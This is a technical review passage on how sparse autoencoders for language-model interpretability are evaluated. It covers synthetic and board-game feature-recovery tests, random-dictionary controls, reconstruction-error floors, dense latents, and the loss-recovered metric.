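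## Controlled tests with known features and random dictionaries

Researchers can't count how many of a language model's features a dictionary has found without a list of those features, so they rely on other scores, such as explained variance or how well a description predicts a latent's firing. A dictionary that doesn't match the model might also score well on these. To check this, researchers have trained SAEs on data or models whose features they at least partly know. They have also deliberately made SAEs worse, for example by fixing their directions at random, to see whether the scores drop.

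### Synthetic activations

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, drew 3,200 feature directions at random in a space of 100 dimensions and generated each activation as

x = b₁c₁f₁ + b₂c₂f₂ + … + b₃₂₀₀c₃₂₀₀f₃₂₀₀

Here fᵢ is the direction of feature i, bᵢ is 1 when the feature is present and 0 otherwise, and cᵢ is its strength, which is usually near 1. On average, 20 features are present. The SAEs had the right size (3,200 latents) and the right sparsity (an L0 of 20).

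The team tested TopK, JumpReLU, BatchTopK and Matryoshka SAEs. BatchTopK applies the TopK limit to a whole batch of activations, so one activation can use more latents than another. Matryoshka SAEs nest small dictionaries inside larger ones, and each dictionary has to reconstruct the activation by itself. A feature counted as recovered if at least one decoder column had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with it.

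When every feature was equally common, BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka explained about 67% of the variance (an FVU of 0.33) but recovered almost none of the features. BatchTopK found 3 of the 3,200. TopK found 99.9%. Korznikov and colleagues attribute this to TopK's strict sparsity limit on each activation, which leaves fewer alternative ways to reconstruct it.

They then varied how often the features activated, from about one activation in 16 for the most common features to one in 300,000 for the rarest. This is closer to the long tail that researchers see in practice. All four designs explained 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered only 43% of the features and the others 7–9%, almost all of them among the most frequent.

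This bias follows from the loss, which counts the error on a feature each time the feature appears. With these frequencies, the most common 8% of features account for about 55% of appearances, and the most common 43% account for almost 99%. The features that TopK missed therefore hardly affect explained variance, although they make up more than half of the features. They would matter a lot to someone looking for a rare concept, such as a particular kind of security vulnerability.

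The task is hard partly because the features overlap. Two random directions in 100 dimensions typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.1 in absolute value. With 20 features present, these overlaps add up to a typical error of almost 0.5 in the readout along an absent feature's direction. Dozens of the 3,180 absent features then have readouts as large as that of a present feature. An encoder that applies one linear map and a cutoff will confuse absent features with present ones even if the dictionary is correct. Still, TopK's success with equally common features shows that an SAE can learn the directions.

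Korznikov and colleagues argue that a more realistic setting, with correlated features, would only be harder, but the overlap may be milder in a real model. In their experiments on Gemma 2 2B, the main SAEs use 160 active latents in 2,304 dimensions, or one for every 14, while the synthetic data have one active feature for every 5. Training can also arrange a model's features so that those that occur together interfere less, which doesn't happen with random directions. So 7–9% is a poor estimate of the share of a language model's features that an SAE finds. The counterexample still applies, because it shows that an SAE can explain about 70% of the variance, more than the 65% lower bound for Claude 3 Sonnet, with a dictionary that is almost entirely wrong.

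A larger generator includes some of the missing structure. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *SynthSAEBench*, combine correlated features, hierarchies, and a mix of common and rare features. There are 16,384 features in 768 dimensions, and the recommended SAEs have 4,096 latents, so no dictionary can find everything. Every feature is a direction by construction, and Chanin and Garriga-Alonso argue that a design that fails under these conditions has little hope on a real model. (*Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, a 2026 audit of benchmark scores, uses the same generator to compare 35 trained SAEs with a perfect dictionary.)

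Korznikov and colleagues also ran their four designs on this data. TopK with 20 active latents and BatchTopK with 100 both explained about 89% of the variance, but the average best match between true and learned directions was 0.64 for TopK and 0.49 for BatchTopK. Some SAEs use matching pursuit, which picks latents one at a time, each to reduce the error left by the earlier ones. Shi and colleagues describe how these SAEs reconstruct this data well by exploiting the overlap between features, without recovering the features themselves.

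Recovery rates from different papers are hard to compare because they depend on the cutoff for a match. Plascencia required a cosine similarity of 0.95, and no setting in his 200 main runs recovered more than 3.6% of features on average. With the best of the five penalties he compared, about 9% of features had a match above 0.90.

### Too few active latents

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso argue in *Sparse but Wrong* that L0 has a correct value, and that an SAE with a lower L0 learns incorrect feature directions. Papers that introduce a new SAE design usually plot reconstruction error against L0 and prefer the design with the lowest curve, which treats the choice of L0 as a matter of preference.

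Their smallest test has five perpendicular features, each present 40% of the time, so two are present on average. Feature 0 tends to occur with each of the other four, which are otherwise unrelated. An SAE with an L0 of 2 learned all five features exactly. They started another SAE from the correct dictionary but gave it an L0 of 1.8. BatchTopK allows fractional values because it averages over a batch. Training moved this SAE away from the correct dictionary, and the latents for the other four features each picked up some of feature 0's direction. When they reversed the correlation, so that feature 0 tended to be absent when the others were present, those latents picked up a negative amount of feature 0's direction.

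This is a form of hedging caused by too few active latents rather than too narrow a dictionary. The negative case is a particular problem for language models because most pairs of topics rarely occur together. In the paper's example, a latent for French poetry might include a negative component of the Harry Potter feature.

In a larger test with 50 correlated features, about 11 of which were present at a time, the loss favored the wrong dictionary. With an L0 of 5, the trained SAE had a mean squared error of 2.73, while the correct dictionary, restricted to the same number of active latents, had an error of 4.88. The correct dictionary has to leave out about half of the features present, while latents that mix features restore part of what is missing, as in the earlier hedging calculation. *Sparse but Wrong* proves that when L0 is below the true number of active features, the correct dictionary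 is not a local minimum of the error.

On the usual plot, the wrong SAE looks better than the correct one whenever L0 is too low. A researcher who compared designs this way would reject a method that found the right features.

Too high an L0 also causes mixing, but it does less harm than too low an L0. At an L0 of 18, many latents were still correct, whereas at 5 every latent was affected. Too high an L0 is also easier to correct during training. SAEs whose L0 started at 20 and fell to 11 learned the correct features, while those whose L0 started at 2 and rose never fully recovered.

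The true L0 of a language model is unknown, so Chanin and Garriga-Alonso used a proxy, the average absolute cosine similarity between pairs of decoder columns. Latents that mix the same features raise this average, and in the synthetic data it was lowest at the true L0. They then trained SAEs with 32,768 latents on Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B. The average rose sharply once L0 fell below about 200, and SAEs with an L0 near 200 also did best on a set of more than 100 probing tasks. Many public SAEs have an L0 below 100, including the Gemma SAE with the "short" latent.

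The evidence for an L0 near 200 is weaker than the synthetic result. On one Gemma layer the proxy is almost flat over a wide range of L0, so it is better at ruling out a very low L0 than at finding the right one. There may also be no single right value, because at an L0 of 750 some latents in Gemma seemed to have become purer and others more mixed. A correct L0 also isn't enough. Korznikov and colleagues set theirs to the true value, and three of the four designs still failed.

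### Latents that match a direction but never fire

Most of these recovery figures are based only on comparing directions. Bal (2026), in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, also checked whether the matching latents fire. The toy model compresses 32 features into 8 dimensions. After training, it represented the 22 features with the highest weight in the loss and dropped the other 10. Bal trained TopK SAEs with 128 latents on the model's activations and matched each of the 22 features to the decoder column with the highest cosine similarity, ignoring sign. Bal then presented each feature alone 500 times and checked whether its matched latent fired.

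The better SAE, with four active latents, had a latent matching each of the 22 features with a cosine similarity above 0.90. But two of these latents never fired when their feature was present, even though their cosine similarities were 0.9997 and 0.9998.

This happens because one number stores two features, as in the earlier example. Latent 78 points along feature 1 and fires whenever that feature is present. Feature 8 points in almost exactly the opposite direction, so it also matches latent 78's column when the sign is ignored. But a latent can't take negative values, so latent 78 stays at zero when only feature 8 is present. Korznikov and colleagues keep the sign in their measure, which would rule out this match.

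The SAE probably still captures feature 8. Each feature is present in 5% of the inputs, with a strength between 0 and 1. Ignoring two features altogether would add about 0.03 to the squared error, assuming that their directions have a length near 1. Bal reports a total error of only about 0.01 for this type of SAE, so other latents probably reconstruct both features. However, a latent whose column matches a feature may not be a usable detector for it. Someone who monitored latent 78 to catch feature 8 would never catch it, although forcing the latent to a negative value does raise feature 8 in the toy model's output.

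The paper's abstract gives a much higher figure, reporting that up to 77% of recovered features in a worse SAE have latents that never fire. This refers to 17 of the 22 best matches in an SAE with 13 active latents, but the text identifies only one of the 17 as having a similarity above 0.90. In a cleaner rerun, 18 features had a similarity above 0.90, and three of them had latents that never fired.

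Bal also tried the test on a published SAE for GPT-2 small, using 83 concepts such as astronomy and beekeeping. Since the true directions are unknown, Bal estimated each one from eight prompts about the concept and eight others, and lowered the threshold to 0.5. Seven concepts passed. The latent for one of them never fired, but seven concepts are too few to estimate a rate. A single latent was also the closest match for eight unrelated concepts, including astronomy, cryptography and law. This latent could be highly polysemantic, but errors in the estimated directions could produce the same result, since each estimate used only eight prompts per side.

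### Chess and Othello

Board games are a middle ground between synthetic data and language. A model trained on games is a transformer that learned its features in training, but researchers can list many of the facts it ought to represent. In *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability*, Karvonen, Wright and colleagues (2024) used one small model trained on 16 million chess games and another trained on 20 million Othello games. The games were lists of moves with no description of the board, yet the chess model predicts a legal move 99.8% of the time, and linear probes can recover the positions of the pieces from its activations.

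For chess, there are 12 kinds of piece and 64 squares, which gives 768 facts of the form "there is a white knight on f3". Karvonen and colleagues scored SAEs against this list in two ways:

- **Coverage.** For each fact, find the latent whose firing predicts it best, and take that latent's F1 score. Coverage is the average over all facts.
- **Board reconstruction.** For each fact, collect the latents that are right at least 95% of the time when they fire. On new games, predict the fact whenever any of these latents fires, and compute the F1 score of the resulting board.

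The best results were:

| | Chess coverage | Chess board reconstruction | Othello coverage | Othello board reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAEs on the trained model | 0.48 | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.95 |
| SAEs on a model with random weights | 0.11 | 0.01 | 0.27 | 0.08 |
| Linear probes on the trained model | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

The gap between 0.48 and 0.85 suggests that many latents are reliable but incomplete. For example, if five latents each fire on a different fifth of the positions with a knight on f3, and never fire otherwise, each has an F1 score of only 0.33. Coverage for this fact is therefore 0.33, even though the five together fire on every position with the knight there. A researcher looking for a single "knight on f3" latent would find one that misses four in five of those positions.

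The probes unsurprisingly did better, since they learned from labeled examples of each fact and the SAEs had no labels. But their accuracy shows that almost all of the information can be recovered linearly from the activations, so the shortfall comes from the SAEs rather than the activations. Some of it may be due to the rule for rebuilding the board, which discards every latent that is right less than 95% of the time. The team warns that another rule could give quite different results.

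Some of these differences did not show up in the usual scores. SAEs with 4,096 and 8,192 latents looked equally good on L0 and on how well the model still predicted moves from their reconstructions, but those with 8,192 latents did better on the board scores.

A high score can also come from facts that are easy to guess. Shi and colleagues point out that the SAEs had a board reconstruction score of 0.52 at layer 1 of the chess model, where probes find little information about the board. This score came from pieces still on their starting squares, and leaving those squares out cut it to 0.01. A test on a language model could have the same problem if, say, a latent for "legal text" only detected the word "hereby". Shi and colleagues found no similar control in language model benchmarks.

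These SAEs are early designs from 2024, and their exact scores may be a poor guide to current ones. The list of facts is a more lasting limitation. The latents usually tracked pieces by whose turn it was ("my king is pinned") and not by color, so the team used only the activations just before White's moves, where the two descriptions coincide. They could do this because they understood the game, but such a mismatch between the list and the latents is harder to spot in a language model.

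### Random models and random dictionaries

The SAEs on a randomly weighted chess model recovered almost nothing of the board, so the board scores depend on what the model learned. The same control gave a different result for language models in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025). One likely reason is that a transformer with random weights still receives the text, so its activations differ from word to word, and a latent that fires on a single word is easy to describe. A good description of a latent may therefore be evidence only about the text, not about what the model learned.

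Korznikov and colleagues kept the trained model and spoiled the SAE. They trained three kinds of control on Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3 8B, using 500 million tokens for each SAE:

- **Frozen decoder.** The decoder columns stay at their random starting values, and the rest of the SAE trains normally.
- **Soft-frozen decoder.** Each column can move, but must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random start.
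- **Frozen encoder.** The encoder directions stay random, and the SAE learns only the decoder and the cutoffs for firing.

The soft-frozen version came from an observation about ordinary training. After 5% of its training, one JumpReLU SAE explained 80% of the variance, even though most of its columns were still close to their initial values. At the end of training, it explained 86%.

The team compared the controls with fully trained SAEs on several standard scores. For automated interpretability, GPT-4o-mini described 200 latents from each SAE, and a second copy used each description to predict which of 100 passages made the latent fire. For probing, a classifier tried to identify a concept, such as a language or a profession, from one latent. For causal editing, the team replaced some of the latents for "Paris" with those for "Tokyo" and checked whether the model's answer for the city's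 country changed to Japan while its answer for the language stayed French.

The headline result is that the controls almost match the trained SAEs: 0.87 against 0.90 on automated interpretability, 0.69 against 0.72 on probing with one latent, and 0.73 against 0.72 on causal editing. But these figures take the best control for each score. No single control did this well on everything, as the results for BatchTopK at layer 12 of Gemma show:

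| | Explained variance | Probing, one latent | Probing, five latents | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.64 |

Probing and automated interpretability scores depend only on when a latent fires, which the encoder determines. When the decoder is frozen, the encoder can still learn, so the 0.69 on probing shows little about random firing patterns. The frozen encoder is the more relevant control for these two scores, and it did worse. It scored 0.64 on probing, and only about 30% of its latents scored above 0.7 on automated interpretability. Guessing gives 0.50 on both. These results are still better than one might expect from random directions. Korznikov and colleagues explain that among tens of thousands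 of latents, some will line up with a concept by chance.

The soft-frozen decoder is also not fully random, because its columns can move during training. A column of length 1 that keeps a cosine similarity of 0.8 with its starting direction can have a similarity of 0.6 with a feature perpendicular to that direction, because 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. This is a large overlap, though not a close match. Tightening the limit to 0.95 reduces the maximum overlap to about 0.31. Under the tighter limit, the scores fell only slightly, to 0.64 on probing and 0.68 on causal editing, so the columns' freedom to move explains at most part of the result.

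With five latents per concept, the best control fell short of the trained SAE by 3.0–7.9% across the models and layers, usually a wider gap than with one latent. The trained SAEs and the controls were each trained three times, and the trained SAEs were significantly better in all 30 comparisons of explained variance, 21 of 30 for single-latent probing, and 20 of 30 for causal editing. So "match" overstates the overall result, though the differences are small for a comparison between a learned dictionary and a partly random one.

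Causal editing was informative at only one of the three sites. At layer 19 of Gemma and in Llama, nearly every SAE, trained or not, scored about 0.5. The score averages whether the intended fact changed and whether the other facts stayed the same, so an edit that does nothing would get about 0.5.

The controls did about as well for TopK as for the other designs. TopK's near-perfect recovery on synthetic data is therefore no evidence that it finds Gemma's features, and Korznikov and colleagues attribute that recovery to the simplified data. They describe their findings as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs rather than a judgment of the method, and recommend that papers on new designs report the same controls.

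At least one test does separate trained dictionaries from random ones. It uses the sentences about Mary and John in which GPT-2 small must supply the right name. Makelov and colleagues copied in an activation from a sentence with different names, which changes the model's answer in a known way, and then tried to produce the same change by editing only a few latents. According to Shi and colleagues, SAEs with decoders frozen at random values did markedly worse than trained ones. A few random directions can't easily add up to a specific change, whereas a probe can succeed if just one latent in thousands happens to correlate with a concept.

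Passing this test doesn't show that the latents match the model's features, since any set of directions that produces the right change will pass. The test also requires a task simple enough that researchers know in advance what the edit should do.

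## Measurements of what the reconstruction leaves out

Every SAE trained on a language model leaves some reconstruction error, and whether researchers can remove it depends on what it contains. If it consists of features the dictionary hasn't learned yet, a wider dictionary should reduce it. But an activation may also contain random scatter, or signals present on almost every token, and a sum of a few directions can't reproduce those well at any practical width. The SAE can also add error by activating the wrong latents or getting their strengths wrong. Researchers can't check these possibilities directly, so they have measured how the error changes with width and how well the activation predicts it.

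### Error and width

In 2024, Gao and colleagues trained TopK SAEs of many widths on GPT-4's residual stream and fitted a formula to their FVU. For a width of m and k active latents, it is

FVU = exp(−0.50 + 0.26 ln k − 0.017 ln m − 0.042 ln k ln m) + exp(−1.32 − 0.085 ln k)

For a fixed k, the first term is a power of the width and the second is a constant. With k = 128, the formula becomes

FVU = 2.14·m^(−0.221) + 0.177

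Widening the SAE from 131,072 latents to 16 million lowers the FVU from 0.34 to 0.23, but no amount of widening takes it below 0.177. Allowing more active latents lowers this floor only slowly, by about 6% for each doubling of k. (The formula holds only for small k, because reconstruction becomes trivial once an SAE has about as many active latents as the activation has dimensions.)

Gao and colleagues hadn't expected the error to have a floor, but including one made their fits much better. They suggest that activations may contain unstructured noise, and to test how SAEs would handle it, they trained some on random Gaussian data. Shi and colleagues report that the error in this test fell roughly as the width to the power −0.04, compared with −0.26 for GPT-2 small activations with the same number of dimensions. At those rates, making an SAE 64 times as wide reduces the error to 34% of its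 original value on the real activations and 85% on the noise. Noise is hard to reconstruct because it has no preferred directions, so a new latent helps only with the few points near it. If an activation contained both features and noise, widening the SAE would remove the error on the features first, and the remaining error on the noise would look like a floor.

The control shows that noise could produce such a curve, but not that GPT-4's activations contain noise. Anything else that an SAE learns very slowly, such as a long tail of very rare features, would look similar. An SAE would also be slow to learn a feature that follows a curve in activation space, because approximating the feature takes many straight directions, though Shi and colleagues note that this need not leave a permanent error.

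Gao and colleagues found that wider SAEs need more tokens to finish training. On GPT-4, the number of tokens grew as the width to the power 0.65, so an SAE ten times as wide needs about 4.5 times as many. Larger language models also need wider SAEs to reach the same FVU, and SAE error falls more slowly with width on these models.

### Predicting the error from the activation

Engels and colleagues studied the error itself in 329 published SAEs for three open models. The SAEs for Gemma 2 2B and Gemma 2 9B came from Gemma Scope, and those for Llama 3.1 8B came from a similar collection, Llama Scope. They collected about 247,000 activations and left out the first 200 tokens of each text, which are easier for SAEs to reconstruct. For each SAE, they fitted two linear regressions on 150,000 of the activations and tested them on the rest.

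The first regression predicts the whole error vector from the activation:

e ≈ Bx + c

where B is a matrix and c an offset. Its R², the share of the variation it explains, ranged from 0.15 to 0.72, and was lower for SAEs that were wider or had more active latents. To see what a high value could mean, take the earlier SAE that reconstructed (10, 2, 1) as (9.5, 1.5, 0). If it deletes the third coordinate of every activation, a matrix that copies the third coordinate predicts that part of the error perfectly. Engels and colleagues conclude that SAEs mostly fail to learn some large regions of the activation space.

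The regression must be doing more than correcting for shrinkage. The Gemma reconstructions are about 10% shorter than the activations, and if the regression only corrected for that, the predicted error would point in the same direction as the activation. The cosine similarity between the two was only about 0.5.

The second regression predicts only the squared length of the error, ‖e‖², again from a weighted sum of the activation's entries. The paper gives an R² of 0.70 to 0.95, with worse predictions in the first and last few layers. In most layers, the activation was a much better predictor than the identity of the token, the number of active latents, the length of the activation or the language model's own loss.

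A linear function of the activation x can predict the squared length of the error if the error consists of missing features that are either on or off. Suppose an SAE lacks two features with perpendicular directions f₁ and f₂, whose strengths are 2 and 3 when present. If both are present, the error is 2f₁ + 3f₂, and its squared length is 4 + 9 = 13. The weighted sum (2f₁ + 3f₂)·x is also 13. If only the first is present, both quantities are 4, and if only the second is, both are 9. This works for any number of missing features, but only approximately if their strengths vary or their directions overlap.

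Missing features would explain both results, but the error could also contain a lot of noise. If the activation x contains random scatter that the SAE leaves out, a linear map can predict that scatter from x because x includes it. The second regression might not reveal the scatter either. Scatter across hundreds of dimensions has nearly the same squared length on every token, so it raises the average error without adding much variation for the regression to explain. The second regression does show that changes in the error's size from token to token depend on what the activation contains.

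Shi and colleagues caution that the first regression's R² is an average over the coordinates of the error, which have different variances, so it isn't necessarily the share of the total error that the regression predicts. The paper's summary that about half of the error vector is predictable is therefore only a rough estimate.

### Linear and nonlinear error

Engels and colleagues call the predicted part, Bx + c, the linear error, and the rest the nonlinear error. The two behave differently as SAEs get wider. In the middle layers that the team studied most closely, the linear error shrank and the nonlinear error stayed about the same, as long as L0 was fixed. (At other layers, the nonlinear error seemed to shrink somewhat too.)

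For layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, they compared SAEs of seven widths, from 16,384 to about a million latents, with an L0 of about 60. The nonlinear error was close to 0.122 of the activation's variance throughout. For the total, Engels and colleagues fitted the curve

FVU = 0.186 + 2.708·m^(−0.317)

They attribute the part that falls with width to features absent from the dictionary. The floor of 0.186 is higher than the nonlinear error, which leaves 0.064 of linear error that widening would not remove. The two fits together give this breakdown:

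| Width | Total FVU | Absent features | Other linear error | Nonlinear error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16,384 | 0.311 | 0.125 | 0.064 | 0.122 |
| 131,072 | 0.251 | 0.065 | 0.064 | 0.122 |
| 1,048,576 | 0.219 | 0.033 | 0.064 | 0.122 |
| No limit | 0.186 | 0 | 0.064 | 0.122 |

Absent features account for 40% of the error in the narrowest SAE and 15% in the widest. Halving their remaining contribution in the widest SAE would take about nine times as many latents. An SAE with 16 million latents would have an FVU of about 0.20.

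To explain the other two columns, the team models an activation as a sum of sparse features plus a dense part that no small set of directions can capture. The error then comes from features the SAE hasn't learned, the dense part, and mistakes the SAE makes in representing the features it has learned. The team suggests that the linear error comes mostly from the unlearned features and the dense part, while the nonlinear error comes mostly from the SAE's mistakes.

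They tested this interpretation in a simulation, using an SAE's reconstructions in place of real activations so that they knew every feature. They removed latents to imitate absent features, added noise to the activations to imitate the dense part, and added noise to the reconstructions to imitate the SAE's mistakes. The estimates correlated at 0.98 with the amount of noise added to the activations and at 0.90 with the amount added to the reconstructions.

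But the method failed when the team built the activations from 100,000 random directions instead. The estimated nonlinear error should have stayed flat as they removed features, but it rose and fell, even with no added noise. The breakdown in the table therefore relies on real activations being more like an SAE's reconstructions than like sums of random directions. That is plausible, since training organizes a model's features, but it is close to what the method is supposed to help establish.

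### Tests of the two parts

If the linear error contains more unlearned features than the nonlinear error, a new SAE should reconstruct it more accurately. Engels and colleagues trained one SAE on the linear error of a Gemma 2 9B dictionary and another on its nonlinear error. The first had a fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) of 0.54, and the second had 0.59. Latents from the SAE trained on linear error also scored about 5 percentage points higher on automated interpretability.

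Both differences are in the expected direction, but they are small for two things that are supposed to be different in kind. The SAE trained on the nonlinear error still explained 41% of its variance, so this error clearly has some structure. An FVU of 0.54 is a poor result for the linear error if it consists largely of sparse features that an SAE could learn. The split is also defined by what a linear map can predict, which, as Shi and colleagues point out, doesn't guarantee that the remainder consists only of nonlinear features.

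Another test was whether a better encoder would help. An SAE's encoder chooses the active latents in a single step, and it may choose badly. The team kept the dictionary fixed and replaced the encoder with gradient pursuit, which, like matching pursuit, adds active latents step by step to reduce the remaining error. With the same number of active latents, this lowered the total FVU by 3–5%, but the nonlinear error hardly changed. If the nonlinear error does come from the SAE's own mistakes, most of them are probably in the dictionary's directions or result from the limit on active latents. (Gradient pursuit is a greedy method and can miss the best combination, so the encoder may be responsible for somewhat more than this test suggests.)

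Some of the missing information is available elsewhere in the model. The residual stream at one layer is the residual stream at the previous layer plus the outputs of the sublayers in between, and Gemma Scope has SAEs for each of these. Reconstructions from those SAEs predicted up to about 10% of the total error at layer 20, and between 4% and 14% of the nonlinear error. This might help someone trace a computation through several layers, but it leaves most of the error unexplained.

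Engels and colleagues also tested whether a small SAE's squared error on each token, multiplied by a single constant, could predict a larger SAE's squared error on the same token. The predictions were good, though less so when the SAEs differed more in width. So large SAEs mostly reconstruct the same tokens poorly as small ones do. The linear error on individual tokens also shrank with width, while the nonlinear error stayed roughly constant.

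This matters to anyone studying a particular passage. Suppose a small SAE has an average FVU of 0.30 but an FVU of 0.60 on that passage. A wider SAE might have an average of 0.22, but the passage would probably still be among those it reconstructs worst. The researcher also cannot assume that the missing part is irrelevant, since both the linear and the nonlinear error worsen the model's predictions roughly in proportion to their size.

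### The extrapolated floor

The figure of 0.186 is an estimate of what would happen at infinite width, based on SAEs with at most about a million latents. Over this range, a curve with no floor can look almost identical. For example,

FVU = 0.372·m^(−0.04) + 12.8·m^(−0.555)

stays within 0.001 of the fitted curve at all seven widths. Its first term falls at the rate that Gao and colleagues found for Gaussian noise, and it goes all the way to zero, though extremely slowly. With a billion latents, this curve gives an FVU of 0.16 and the fitted one gives 0.19. Nobody could tell the two apart using the existing dictionaries.

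In principle, no floor on reconstruction error can hold at every width, because an infinitely wide SAE could reconstruct everything perfectly. Shi and colleagues point out that the known lower bounds on interference between overlapping features apply to linear readouts and so don't imply a floor for SAEs, which are nonlinear.

The floor also depends on how researchers train the SAE. Gao and colleagues found that without countermeasures, up to 90% of the latents could stop firing during training, which substantially increased the error. After they changed how they initialized the encoder and added a loss term for inactive latents, only 7% of the latents in their 16-million-latent SAE were inactive. A researcher who fitted a curve to the earlier SAEs might have mistaken a training problem for a property of GPT-4.

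Even so, widening the SAE looks no more promising in practice, because under both curves, going from one million latents to 16 million would lower the FVU by less than 0.03. The floor is therefore a reasonable guide to how much the next few doublings in width will help, though it is weak evidence about what an SAE could ever express.

### Dense latents

One possible source of persistent error is a signal present on most tokens. An SAE has to use one of its active latents for such a signal on almost every token, which leaves noticeably fewer for other signals when it can use only 60. If a model had a hundred independent signals like this, they would outnumber the active latents, and the SAE would have to leave some of them in the error.

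Most SAEs contain some dense latents, which *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (Sun, Stolfo and colleagues, 2025) defines as latents that fire on more than 10% of tokens. Researchers had suspected that these were artifacts of training, and some had added penalties to get rid of them. To test this, Sun and colleagues took an SAE for layer 25 of Gemma 2 2B, removed the directions spanned by its dense latents from the activations, and trained a new SAE on what remained. If training produced dense latents regardless of the data, new ones should have appeared, but the new SAE had far fewer than the original. Removing the directions of an equal number of non-dense latents did not have this effect. The results were similar for SAEs with 16,384 and 32,768 latents, and longer training didn't reduce the number of dense latents.

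Dense latents also tend to come in pairs that point in nearly opposite directions. For each latent i, the team computed

sᵢ = the largest value, over all other latents j, of cos(encoder i, encoder j) × cos(decoder i, decoder j)

Two latents with opposite directions in both the encoder and decoder have a score close to (−1) × (−1) = 1. Most latents that fired on more than 30% of tokens scored above 0.9. A likely reason is that a latent can't be negative, so the SAE needs two of them to represent a quantity that can be positive or negative. The dictionary then has two latents for what may be a single unit in the model.

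Sun and colleagues looked for what dense latents represent, mostly in Gemma 2 2B, and describe six kinds:

- Position latents track how far a token is from the start of its sentence, its paragraph or the whole text. The sentence and paragraph versions are most common before layer 10.
- Meaningful-word latents, in early layers, tend to fire on nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs.
- Context-binding latents, in the middle layers, stay active over long stretches of text and seem to stand for whatever the passage is currently about.
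- Nullspace latents lie along directions that have little direct effect on which token the model predicts.
- Alphabet latents raise or lower the scores of many possible next tokens that start with the same letter. They become dense only in the last layer.
- Principal-component latents reconstruct the direction in which activations vary the most. Nobody has found a clear meaning for them.

At least one pair of nullspace latents has a function. Removing one of the pair's directions from the activations made the model's predictions more confident. Most of this effect disappeared when the team held fixed the step that rescales the activation before the model's prediction. The direction therefore seems to adjust the model's confidence through that rescaling.

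Context-binding latents are a problem for the idea that each latent has one meaning. In layer 12, one pair distinguished facts about a casino from the search for a buyer in one text, and healthcare from a press conference in another. Sun and colleagues steered the model along each latent in turn and asked another language model which latent's examples the resulting text resembled. The judge rated about 4% of cases unclear when the examples came from the same text, and 71% when they came from other texts. The pair may act like two slots whose contents change from text to text, but the team can't rule out that it represents an abstract property that is hard to put into words. In either case, a fixed label such as "casino" would be wrong for most texts.

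The retraining experiment is good evidence that the dense directions come from the activations. It is weaker evidence about individual latents, because dense latents fire together so often that many different sets of directions would reconstruct the same signals equally well. An SAE could find the right region of the activation space and still mix the model's signals within it. Sun and colleagues also think some dense latents are noisy mixtures of sparse features, and they explain fewer than half of the dense latents they found.

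They didn't measure how much dense structure ends up in the reconstruction error. Their results show that dense signals exist, which makes the dense part of Engels and colleagues' model more plausible, but they don't show that this part accounts for the 0.064 in the table. Both groups suggest giving SAEs a separate component for dense signals. If this removed much of the error that widening the SAE doesn't, it would be better evidence for the dense part than the curve fits are.

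### Recent dictionaries

Newer SAEs can have a lower FVU than the floor of 0.186 for Gemma 2 9B. For example, Korznikov and colleagues' fully trained BatchTopK SAE for Gemma 2 2B had an FVU of 0.15, but it had 160 active latents instead of about 60, and the model and layer were different. So the floor isn't a general limit for SAEs, and FVU figures from different papers are hard to compare unless these settings match.

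Other 2026 results suggest that width and L0 matter less than which activations the SAE reconstructs. In *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs on three sizes of Qwen3, a family of open models from Alibaba. In the smallest, with 1.7 billion parameters, they trained SAEs at every layer on the residual stream, the output of the attention sublayer (which moves information between tokens), and the output of the MLP sublayer (which processes each token separately). The SAEs had about 16,000 or 65,000 latents and an L0 of 80 or 160. They explained a substantial share of the variance nearly everywhere, and doubling L0 changed that share little. In the 4-billion-parameter model, explained variance was high for the residual stream and attention outputs but notably lower for MLP outputs in the middle layers.

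A wider dictionary didn't always improve reconstruction. On the attention output of layer 2 in the smallest model, the SAEs with 65,000 latents had unusually low explained variance at both settings of L0. He and colleagues suggest that the extra latents split features and made training harder, but they didn't test this. A wide dictionary can always match a narrow one by leaving its extra latents unused, so when it does worse, at least some of the error must come from training and not from the limits of what an SAE can express.

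Two later SAE collections are narrower than the million-latent SAEs that Engels and colleagues studied. According to He and colleagues' comparison, the widest SAEs have about 256,000 latents in Gemma Scope 2, Google DeepMind's collection for its Gemma 3 models, and about 80,000 in Qwen-Scope, which covers Qwen models. If the Gemma 2 9B curve applied to them, which is uncertain because the models differ, absent features would make up about a fifth of the error at 256,000 latents and about a third at 80,000.

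## Experiments that run the model on reconstructed activations

An SAE with an FVU of 0.2 may or may not have lost information the model depends on. To find out, researchers run the model on the SAE's reconstructions. The model processes a text as usual up to the SAE's layer, where the researchers replace each token's activation with the SAE's output. The remaining layers then run on the replacements. If the researchers replace the residual stream at every token, the later layers receive only the reconstructions, so they can't use anything the SAE left out.

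They then compare the model's predictions with those from an ordinary run. One measure is the increase in the model's loss, which is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. Another is the KL divergence, which compares all the probabilities:

KL = sum over possible next tokens of p ln(p/q)

Here p is a token's probability in the original model and q is its probability after the replacement. The loss measures how well the altered model predicts text, while the KL divergence measures how closely it matches the original model. Suppose the original model gives the correct token 50% and two wrong ones 40% and 10%. If the replacement swaps the probabilities of the two wrong tokens, the loss stays the same, but the KL divergence is 0.42.

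### Loss recovered

Many papers turn the loss into a percentage, loss recovered, by comparing the SAE with deletion, which means setting the activation to zero:

loss recovered = (loss after deletion − loss with the SAE) / (loss after deletion − normal loss)

Suppose the model's normal loss is 2, deleting the activations raises it to 13, and replacing them with the SAE's reconstructions raises it to only 3. The score is 10/11, or 91%, but the model is far weaker with the reconstructions, since the typical probability it gives the correct token falls from 13.5% to 5%.

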